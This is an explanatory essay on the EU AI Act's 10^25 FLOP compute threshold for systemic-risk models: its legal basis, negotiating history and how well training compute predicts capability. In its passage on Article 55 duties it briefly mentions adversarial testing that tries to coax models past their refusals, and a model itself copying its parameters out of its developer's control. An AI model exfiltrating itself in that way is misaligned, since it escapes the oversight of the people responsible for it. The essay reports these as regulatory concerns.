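# Compute thresholds for systemic risk in the EU AI Act: do they capture capability, and what happens when capability is spread across several smaller models?

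## What does the AI Act require of the most capable models, and where does training compute come in?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (AI). It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages over the following years. Most of the Act deals with uses of AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes four levels of risk in its *AI Act* overview. They range from banned practices, such as social scoring, through high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or marks exams, to uses with little or no risk.

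Sorting by use works badly for a large language model because the same model can draft contracts, write software and answer medical questions, and its provider cannot know everything that other companies will build on it. The legislators therefore wrote a separate chapter for such models, Chapter V, which puts duties on their providers. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", also have to look for dangers in those models and reduce them. Capability formally decides which models belong in this upper tier, but the working test is training compute, measured as the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

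### Models, systems and providers

Chapter V applies to models, which the Act distinguishes from AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* text defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The model is the trained component of the system. A chatbot, for example, is a system made up of one or more models, an interface, standing instructions and perhaps tools such as a web browser. Chapter V still applies to a model when it is built into a product. A company that puts its own model into its own system and sells the system has also placed the model on the market, and must meet the duties for both.

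Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream systems. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping until someone places them on the market. A provider is a person, company or public body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. This applies wherever the provider is based, so a laboratory in California that sells access to its model in the Union is a provider.

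None of these definitions contains a number, so the Commission explained how it reads them in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

### Training compute

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or multiplication, on numbers stored in a format that can represent fractions and very large or very small values. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, as it processes a large amount of data. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Chip makers use a nearly identical abbreviation for operations per second, but the Act's figure of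 10^25 is a total of ten trillion trillion operations, however long they take.

For the commonest kind of language model, a dense transformer (a network in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text), a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of a word. The six comes from the two parts of a training step. The forward pass, in which the network processes the text, takes about two operations for each parameter and token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, in which the training software works out how to change each parameter, takes about four more, which brings the total to six. The Commission gives this formula in the annex to its guidelines as one way for a provider to estimate its total compute.

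Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes a convenient example, because Meta published the figures. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This agrees with the training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 in Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and is nearly four times the threshold. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the same formula to smaller models. Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, comes out at 1.7 × 10^24, about a sixth of the threshold. Its training data contained more than twice as much text as Llama 3.1 405B's, but the model is a fiftieth of the size.

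Mixture-of-experts models contain many blocks of parameters but use only a few of them for any given token. The idle blocks do no arithmetic, so the calculation in *UberWeb* counts only the active parameters. Trinity Large, for instance, has 400 billion parameters in total, almost as many as the large Llama model, but only 13 billion are active at a time. With 17 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 1.3 × 10^24. Using all 400 billion parameters would give about 4.1 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the Act's threshold, which is based on training compute rather than model size.

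### The lower line at 10^23

The Commission also uses training compute to decide whether a model is a general-purpose model. Its guidelines' indicative criterion is that the model took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from text. This compute threshold is one hundredth of the one for systemic risk.

The compute threshold for general-purpose models goes back to a remark in the Act's preamble that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight widely used models of roughly that size, between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 floating-point operations, with most a little above 10^23. The Commission concedes that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality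 and capabilities", but chose it because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of data in one figure that providers can calculate fairly easily.

The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not a general-purpose model even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, because it performs one narrow task. A chess model trained with the same compute fails the second part of the criterion, because it generates neither language nor pictures. A model below 10^23 FLOP that can, exceptionally, do a wide range of things competently is still a general-purpose model. The Commission can change this threshold by revising its guidelines, but the 10^25 threshold is in the Act itself, and the Commission's interpretation cannot remove its legal effects.

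### High-impact capabilities and systemic risk

The upper tier depends on two definitions. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread along the chain of companies and products that use the model. A model can therefore pose a systemic risk only if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that equal or surpass those found in the most advanced general-purpose models.

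Under the two definitions together, a model poses the special risks of the most advanced models if it is as capable as they are. Neither definition names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone to make a pathogen or break into a computer network, and neither includes a test score. The definitions avoid circularity by comparing the model with other models, but the comparison is loose. They do not specify how many models count as "the most advanced", which tests to use, or how far a model may trail the best one and still match it.

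The Commission treats having high-impact capabilities as the same thing as being among the most advanced models, and it expects the level of capability required to rise as models improve. When a provider disputes its model's status, the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. Two models with identical abilities, notified a couple of years apart, could therefore be classified differently, even though they could do the same damage. One could defend this by arguing that society learns to cope with abilities that have become common, but the definitions do not include that argument.

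A rule like this needs something a company can measure before it finishes the model, such as training compute. In *Recital 111*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the legislators called training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", based on the state of the art when the Act entered into force. They also wanted thresholds to be strong predictors of capability and risk. They set the compute threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations.

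### How a model enters the upper tier

*Article 51* of the AI Act places a general-purpose model in the upper tier if it meets either of two conditions. Under Article 51(1)(a), the model must have high-impact capabilities, judged with appropriate technical tools and methods, including indicators and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). Under Article 51(1)(b), the European Commission must have decided that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

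Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so meets condition (a), if the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The article does not presume that a model trained with less compute lacks these capabilities. By the wording of Article 51(1)(a), a model well below the threshold belongs in the upper tier if it matches the most capable models.

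That reading is difficult to apply in practice, though. The Act leaves it to the Commission to specify the benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts, which let it amend or supplement certain parts of a law without a new vote on the whole law. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission said that until it adopts such an act, only two events oblige a provider to notify: the model crosses the 10^25 threshold, or another company makes a sufficiently large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. On this view, a provider whose sub-threshold model turns out to rival the best has nothing to report, and the Commission has to identify the model on its own.

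Article 51(3) also requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make this necessary. On its fact page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the Commission describes the threshold as "currently under review". The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

**Notification.** The European Commission's *Article 52* text requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after its model meets the condition or it becomes known that the model will meet it. The deadline often falls before training begins, because large training runs take months to plan and a company that reserves the chips knows roughly how much computation they will do. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total before the main run starts. If the estimate is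 above the threshold, the two weeks begin. If it is below, the provider must keep monitoring its compute use throughout the model's life, in case later training takes the model over the threshold. The notification must include the estimate, to two significant figures, and explain how the provider arrived at it.

**Contesting the presumption.** When it notifies the Commission, a provider may argue that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. The obvious argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider can submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. The Commission strongly advises it to add any other information relevant to capability, such as the model's architecture, its number of parameters, how its data was selected and which tools it will use. The Commission also considers how far the training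 compute exceeds the threshold, so, all else being equal, the provider has a stronger case for a model at 1.1 × 10^25 than for one at 10^26.

The presumption is still hard to rebut. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It cannot rely on safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, to argue that the model poses no systemic risk. In the Commission's view, such a model still poses the risk, and the safeguards are part of managing it. The duties apply while the Commission considers the objection. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when the provider is told of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

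**Designation.** For a model that has not crossed the line, the Commission can use condition (b) and designate it, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts that supports the AI Office. (The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models.) The Commission must base the decision on the criteria in Annex XIII to the Act. According to Recital 111 these include:

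- the quality or size of the training data
- the number of business users and end users
- the kinds of input and output that the model handles
- its level of autonomy and scalability
- the tools it has access to

The recital calls for an overall assessment, so no single item on the list is a pass-or-fail test. Some items, such as tools and autonomy, reflect what a model can do in use much better than a count of operations does. The number of users has little to do with capability. It is consistent with Article 51(1)(b), under which an equivalent impact is enough, but it fits poorly with the definition of systemic risk, which ties the risk to high-impact capabilities. The Commission can amend the annex by delegated act. Both the article and the recital refer to designating a model, in the singular, which leaves open what the Commission could do about a group of models.

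A designated provider must comply from the moment the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months it can ask for a reassessment if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Under Article 52(1), the Commission can separately designate a provider that should have notified it and did not. The duties then apply retroactively from when the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine the provider for failing to notify. The Commission must also publish a list of all models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

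The threshold mainly determines whether the provider or the Commission has to establish how capable a model is. The provider of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission and, if it disagrees with the classification, prove that the model is less capable than the law presumes. If the model is below the threshold, the provider does not have to notify anyone, and the Commission has to discover the model, gather evidence about it and write a reasoned decision.

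### What a model below the line escapes

The European Commission's *Article 53* text sets out the duties of all providers, and *Article 55* adds duties for the upper tier.

| Duty | General-purpose model without systemic risk | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes, unless free and open-source | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes, unless free and open-source | Yes |
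| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing | No | Yes |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | No | Yes |
| Track and report serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its infrastructure against attack | No | Yes |

The requirements in the upper half of the table are paperwork, but they are useful. A company that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model needs to know what the model can and cannot do, and authors want to know whether a developer has used their books. The technical documentation must describe how the provider tested the model and what it found, but Article 53 does not require the provider to look for dangerous abilities.

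Article 55 requires the provider to carry out adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model do harm, for example by coaxing it past its refusals, to find the weak points before others do. The provider must also assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Commission counts theft of the model's parameters as a serious incident, as well as cases in which the model itself copies them out of the company's control. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, whose chapter on safety and security concerns only the upper tier. Providers outside that tier may also sign up to the chapter, but they are not required to.

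The gap is widest for open models. If a provider releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the parameters, the architecture and information on usage, the duties in the first two rows of the table don't apply either. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a summary of training content, and has a general duty to cooperate with the authorities. The exemption ends once the model counts as posing systemic risk, and the provider then goes from two substantive duties to eight. The Act's rules for AI systems still apply to products that other companies build on a lower-tier model, so a recruitment tool remains high-risk whichever model it uses. But those rules depend on how the product is used, while Article 55 was meant to deal with a model's general ability to cause large-scale harm.

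The duties for new models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then, such as Llama 3.1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require measures against a risk, and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and that a provider can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

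## Why was the line drawn at 10^25 operations?

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no compute threshold and almost nothing about models. It classified AI by use, and the Commission expected no more than 5% to 15% of applications to count as high-risk. According to Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company that supplied a pre-trained model only had to cooperate with the maker of the regulated product. This approach suited the models the Commission had in mind, most of which did one job, such as classifying images.

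The Council of the European Union, where member states' governments negotiate EU laws, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The position extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI but left the details for the Commission to settle later. Kutterer points out that a provider could have stayed outside the rules by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says in *Byte by byte* (2023) that the postponement followed an intense push by large technology companies to shift responsibility onto the businesses that use their models.

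The European Parliament took longer to reach its position, so it could take ChatGPT's spread into account. The position it adopted on 14 June 2023 put duties on the providers of all foundation models, then the usual term for what the Act now calls general-purpose models. Providers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, involve independent experts, and document any remaining risks. Because these duties covered every foundation model, the Parliament did not need a threshold.

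### The tiers of autumn 2023

Lawmakers needed a number once they considered treating some models more strictly than others. Spain held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023 and represented the governments in the trilogue, the three-way negotiation between Council, Parliament and Commission. For the trilogue of 24 October, it circulated a three-tier plan, which the AI company Nyonic (2023) summarised in a statement. All foundation models would have transparency duties, "very capable" ones would have more, and a further tier would cover widely used general-purpose systems. The plan used computing power to identify the very capable models. Nyonic explained the unit as operations per second, which measures speed, not the size of a training run. Kutterer's article contains the same mistake in a footnote, so the measure was evidently new to many people in the debate.

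Google lobbied against the plan, arguing in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) that in such a young field the proposed thresholds "might not be the best proxies for measuring risk", and that hasty changes without proper assessment could miss their aim. Google had an obvious interest, since its own models were likely to fall in the strict tier, but its complaint about the lack of assessment turned out to be fair.

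After the October meeting, a deal on tiers looked close. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*, the Parliament had given up its rules for all foundation models, and the stricter duties would fall mainly on leading, mostly non-European companies. Spain followed up with a draft on 5 November and proposed two days later that the Commission alone should enforce the rules for these models and that the "high-impact" ones should undergo adversarial testing, as the law firm Akin Gump reported in *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023).

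The talks then stalled on 10 November. Germany, France and Italy refused to accept tighter regulation of foundation models (Verfassungsblog, 2023). France and Germany wanted the law to regulate AI systems according to their risk, and not the models themselves (Agence Europe, *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*). This was close to the Commission's starting point in 2021. The Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November that kept the tiers but relied on codes of practice. A technical meeting on 27 November ended without progress (Agence Europe, *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*).

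### From 10^26 to 10^25

The next day the Spanish presidency sent the member states' ambassadors a note with a compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Under this text, a model would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than "10~26" operations, evidently a typo for 10^26, the figure that later reports attributed to the drafts. *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a later draft dated 6 December, puts the figure at 10^25. Other things also changed in those eight days.

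| | Draft of 28 November | Draft of 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute that triggers the presumption | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25 |
| Separate route into the upper tier through market reach | Yes, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the Union | No |
| Providers that must evaluate their models | All providers of general-purpose models | Only those in the upper tier |
| How the Commission changes the thresholds | Implementing acts, which give governments more say | Delegated acts |

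The figure of 10,000 business users remained as one of the criteria that the Commission may consider when it designates a model, according to Kutterer, who worked from a version of 7 December.

The final trilogue began at 3 p.m. on 6 December. Agence Europe reported that the negotiators had settled the rules for foundation models by the time they paused at 1 p.m. the next day. They agreed on the whole Act on 8 December. Some doubt remained until the ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024, according to the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*.

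Negotiators had considered a much wider range than these two figures, from 10^21 to 10^26, according to Kutterer, who cites the think tank The Future Society. The highest candidate was 100,000 times the lowest. The top figure had been in circulation since July 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues suggested in a paper on frontier models that "one simple approach" would be to regulate models above some amount of compute, "for example 10^26 FLOP". They offered it as an illustration and did not derive it from any measurement of danger.

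Neither draft's article on classification gives a reason for its figure. In its covering note of 28 November, the presidency mentions two quantitative thresholds but explains neither. After the deal, the Commission told journalists that 10^25 was an "initial threshold" that it could update and combine with other benchmarks, according to *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, a TechCrunch article copied on techcom.pages.dev. That is a reason to worry less about the number, but it doesn't explain why the negotiators chose it.

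So the reason for the drop has to be inferred, and the other changes in the table offer some clues. Under the November draft, GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT, could probably have entered the upper tier through its business users, whatever its training compute. The negotiators then removed that route, which left compute as the only automatic test, and a threshold of 10^26 would probably have covered no model then on the market. They had also just limited model evaluation to the upper tier, so if they had kept that threshold, the Act would probably have required evaluation only of models that did not yet exist.

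The definition of high-impact capabilities fits this reading. Both drafts, like the final Act, tied these capabilities to the most advanced models. The most advanced models of 2023 therefore had them by definition, and a presumption that missed all of those models would have made little sense. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, had told Euronews (2023) in October that any definition would include models such as ChatGPT.

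It is less clear why governments that had opposed the whole tier accepted a lower line for it. The lower line and the lighter duties below it may have been parts of one bargain, since the companies above the line were mostly not European and smaller European developers no longer had to evaluate their models. But nothing in the two drafts confirms this, and it would explain only the order of magnitude. Nobody seems to have had a reason to prefer 10^25 to, say, 2 × 10^25, except that it is a round number.

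### The American line at 10^26

Meanwhile, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had set a reporting threshold at the higher figure, 10^26 operations, a few weeks before the same number appeared in the Council's draft. The timing suggests that the draft's figure came from the order or from the July paper, though again there is no proof.

The order required less of companies than the AI Act does. Heim and Koessler (2024) compare the two rules in *Training Compute Thresholds*. A company planning or training a model above 10^26 operations had to tell the US government, report how it protected the model's parameters, and share the results of any adversarial testing. The order did not require the testing itself. It also set a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, and the EU rule has no equivalent. Smith, Stanley and colleagues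 (2024) explain to American companies, in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, that the two regimes targeted some of the same models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Heim and Koessler compare the thresholds with the leading models of mid-2024, which they place between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The American threshold was above these models, so it was meant for future ones, whose abilities were still unknown. The European threshold also covered the leading models of the time, on the view that they might already show warning signs. A threshold of 10^24 would have given a wider margin of safety but put many harmless models through the procedure.

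The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so the tenfold increase from 10^25 to 10^26 operations would take around twenty months. A legislator who chose 10^26 in late 2023 was in effect choosing to start with the models of 2025.

Heim and Koessler also argue that, other things being equal, stricter duties call for a higher threshold, because a crude measure should not impose heavy costs on many companies. The two jurisdictions did the opposite, attaching the heavier duties to the lower threshold. Heim and Koessler are still fairly relaxed about the European rule, because a provider can contest the presumption and the code of practice can make the costlier safeguards depend on a model's evaluation results.

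### Which models it caught

Very few models appeared to meet the new criterion in December 2023, according to a TechCrunch article reposted by AIPressRoom. By July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, one model available in the EU had officially crossed 10^25 operations, Inflection-2 from the American company Inflection AI. Outside researchers estimated that GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 had also crossed it, and there may have been a handful more. No developer had reported a model above 10^26.

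Most of these entries are estimates because the companies had not published their training compute. Even for GPT-4, the model everyone had in mind, the legislators had to rely on outsiders' calculations to judge whether it exceeded the threshold. They also could not require the companies to disclose the figure, since the notification duty only began to apply in August 2025.

### What "initial" means in recital 111

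In recital 111 of the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the legislators wrote that "an initial threshold of floating point operations should be set". They wanted it adjusted as technology and industry develop, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient, and supplemented with benchmarks and indicators of capability. They also wanted the AI Office to consult scientists, industry, civil society and other experts on this. A recital only helps to interpret a law and imposes no duty by itself, but Article 51(3) contains the power to amend the threshold, and both drafts already included a similar power.

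The recital leaves open whether the threshold should go up or down, and its two examples support opposite changes. Algorithmic improvements let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a threshold meant to mark a fixed level of capability would have to fall. More efficient hardware leaves the number of operations unchanged but makes each one cheaper. More companies can then afford to cross the threshold, including some with few resources for compliance, and Heim and Koessler count this as a reason to raise it. If high-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models of the day, and these use ever more compute, the threshold should probably rise too.

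The recital also describes a model as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". In the November draft, either could place a model in the upper tier. The negotiators deleted the second criterion from the article but apparently left it in the recital, which makes reach look more important than it is in the operative text.

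The recital suggests that the 10^25 threshold is provisional. The legislators expected better tests to be developed, partly because a model's full abilities may only become clear once people are using it. Kutterer had already predicted in January 2024 that any compute threshold would become less useful over time, since smaller models trained on more and better data were beginning to outperform larger ones.

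### Is the number arbitrary?

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, argues in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) that thresholds such as 10^25 and 10^26 "are arbitrary and lack scientific grounding". Osogami objects to the numbers more than to training compute as a measure, and also calls training compute one of the most reliable metrics available for the performance and risks of existing models, which have tended to improve in a regular way as developers added compute.

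Any threshold would be partly arbitrary, since nothing special happens to a model between 9.9 × 10^24 and 1.01 × 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler argue that the threshold should serve only as an initial filter to pick out models worth a closer look. Other regulators use thresholds this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before it begins a full ecological risk assessment, and the EU's Digital Services Act gives extra duties to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. A filter has to be easy to apply and available early, but it can be crude if a more precise assessment follows.

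Training compute has these practical advantages. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. A thousand of them would need a year to reach 10^25, and longer in practice because real training runs don't reach full speed. A university group or a small company is unlikely to cross that threshold by accident, and a company that does cross it can probably pay for an evaluation.

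I think, though, that the filter argument defends having a number much better than it defends this one.

The figure of 45 million users is about a tenth of the Union's population, so critics can see the reasoning and dispute it. For the lower line at 10^23, the Commission published estimates for eight models. The legislators gave no comparable account of 10^25, although moving it by one order of magnitude would have determined whether any models fell in the upper tier. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published an external study, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), after the number had become law. Google's 2023 complaint about the lack of prior assessment is reasonably well founded on this point.

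Some critics of the threshold also offer a more pragmatic defence of it. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for a Brussels think tank whose project had support from Amazon and Microsoft, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) object that a compute threshold diverts effort from the risks themselves to counting operations. But they concede that it allowed the law to move forward without a long argument over criteria that the Commission still has to specify. They expect the threshold to matter less as the AI Office gains experience, and suggest that the number of users would be a more robust measure. However, an early filter has to work before a model is released, when nobody knows how many users it will have.

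The threshold therefore had a rationale, since it sits just below the training compute of the leading models of 2023, where a rule about "the most advanced" models had to begin. That rationale weakens every year the threshold stays the same. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were about to cross it, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and governments.

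## How well does training compute predict what a model can do?

The 10^25 threshold rests on the assumption that a model trained with more compute can do more. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, say that training compute correlates with loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and the errors add up. If each correlation were 0.8 and the errors were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

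Much of the disagreement over compute thresholds comes from conflating a model's loss, its test performance and its danger. A supporter may cite scaling laws as evidence about danger, although they describe how loss changes with compute. A critic may respond with a small model that does well on a general knowledge test, but that performance also has little to do with danger.

### From compute to loss

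A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to its training compute, or to its size and the amount of training data.

The best-known scaling law dates from 2022 and is by now a piece of history, but it is still the easiest one to calculate with. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and just over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to their final losses. It usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model that the team then built to test its conclusions:

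L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss at the end of training.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict with certainty how a text continues.
- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters.
- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text.
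- A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers estimated, along with E, from their training runs.

Compute enters the formula only through the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), since total training compute is about 6 × N × D. The Chinchilla team concluded that a developer with a larger compute budget should increase parameters and data in equal proportion, and it trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter.

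With that ratio one can compare a model exactly at the Act's threshold with one trained on a tenth of the compute. If D is 20N, the total compute is 120 × N². A budget of 10^25 FLOP then pays for a model with 289 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens, and 10^24 FLOP pays for 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, which give:

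10^25 FLOP: L ≈ 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.11 = 1.85

10^24 FLOP: L ≈ 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.15 = 1.92

These constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure in the 2022 paper and found that the published formula didn't fit them. The 2022 paper had rounded the constants too much, and its fitting software had stopped before reaching the best fit, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. The corrected constants give 1.91 for the larger model and 1.96 for the smaller one.

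So ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.05 to 0.07. On the corrected figures, the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model gives to the right token rises from 14.1% to 14.8%. Most of the loss is E, which no model can get rid of, and the part above E falls by a third, from 0.142 to 0.095. Whether the improvement counts as small or large depends on which measure is used, and neither measures which tasks the model can do.

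The first link is still the best supported of the three. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues reproduce Epoch AI's plot of 231 language models, which clearly shows lower loss for larger training runs. The Chinchilla formula has also held up fairly well. It accounts for more than 99% of the variation in loss on several full sets of training runs in *Skaling* (2026), which compares it with a newer law.

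The formula is less accurate for models much larger than those used to fit it. On two of the data sets in *Skaling*, its errors were about three and six times as large for models far outside the fitted range as for models inside it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports the same weakness on Hoffmann's data, where predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted models and the predicted ones widened. The larger model in the example above has about 18 times as many parameters as the largest model used to fit the formula, so the second decimal place in those losses is not very reliable.

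Developers have also moved away from the ratio of 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice to scale parameters and data together is robust, but that advice applies only to getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers train a small model on far more text than the ratio calls for, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards.

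Two models with the same training compute can therefore have different losses. Qwen3-8B took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train and had 4,500 training tokens per parameter. For a model of that shape, the corrected formula gives a loss of about 2.01, which is worse than the 1.96 it gives for a balanced model trained with about 40% less compute (10^24 FLOP). The real Qwen3-8B was trained on different data, so 2.01 is not an estimate of its actual loss. But the calculation shows how strongly loss depends on the division of compute between model size and data, which the Act's threshold ignores.

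### What a small difference in loss leaves open

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most tokens have nothing to do with any ability a regulator would worry about. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from giving the right answer a probability of 10% to giving it 90%. The model has gone from bad to good at arithmetic, but its loss has fallen by only ln(9)/1000, or about 0.002, which is less than a twentieth of the difference between the two models above. The same drop could come from slightly better guesses about punctuation. Two models with identical losses could also have different strengths, if one had trained on more code and the other on more novels.

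Another difficulty is that many tasks succeed only if every step is right, so steady improvement on each step looks like a sudden jump in the success rate for the whole task. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right 80% of the time completes the whole task in 11% of attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 95% about 60%.

Researchers have observed such jumps and call them emergence. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, reports that early models in the development of GPT-3 scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance rose well above chance. Some researchers argue that the jumps come from how the tests are scored, since all-or-nothing scoring hides gradual progress. This is probably right in many cases, and a finer measure might help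 forecast an ability. But the all-or-nothing score can still be the one that matters to a regulator, because someone who wants working software needs the whole program to run.

Models trained with the same amount of compute can differ in capability, and a compute threshold would not distinguish between them. In the Chinchilla paper, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model with the same compute budget as an earlier one, Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and used more than four times as much text. The new model, Chinchilla, beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, an improvement of more than 7% over Gopher.

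### Compute and test scores

Most studies of general capability skip loss and compare compute directly with benchmark scores. This is sensible because developers often don't publish their losses, and losses measured on different texts aren't comparable.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the most detailed recent study. It covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and compares each model's training compute, estimated with the 6 × N × D rule, with its score on MMLU-Pro, another broad test. Its regression separates the effect of compute from general progress in methods over the period, the developer's own techniques, and factors specific to the individual model.

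More training compute clearly improves performance, and the gain is large. With the developer and the period held constant, ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

But scores differed a great deal among models with similar compute. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models and 45% among the 122 models from ten major developers. These shares are low for a sample in which the models near the top of the range had used over 1,300 times as much compute as those near the bottom. Compute would presumably explain less in a group of models that had used similar amounts.

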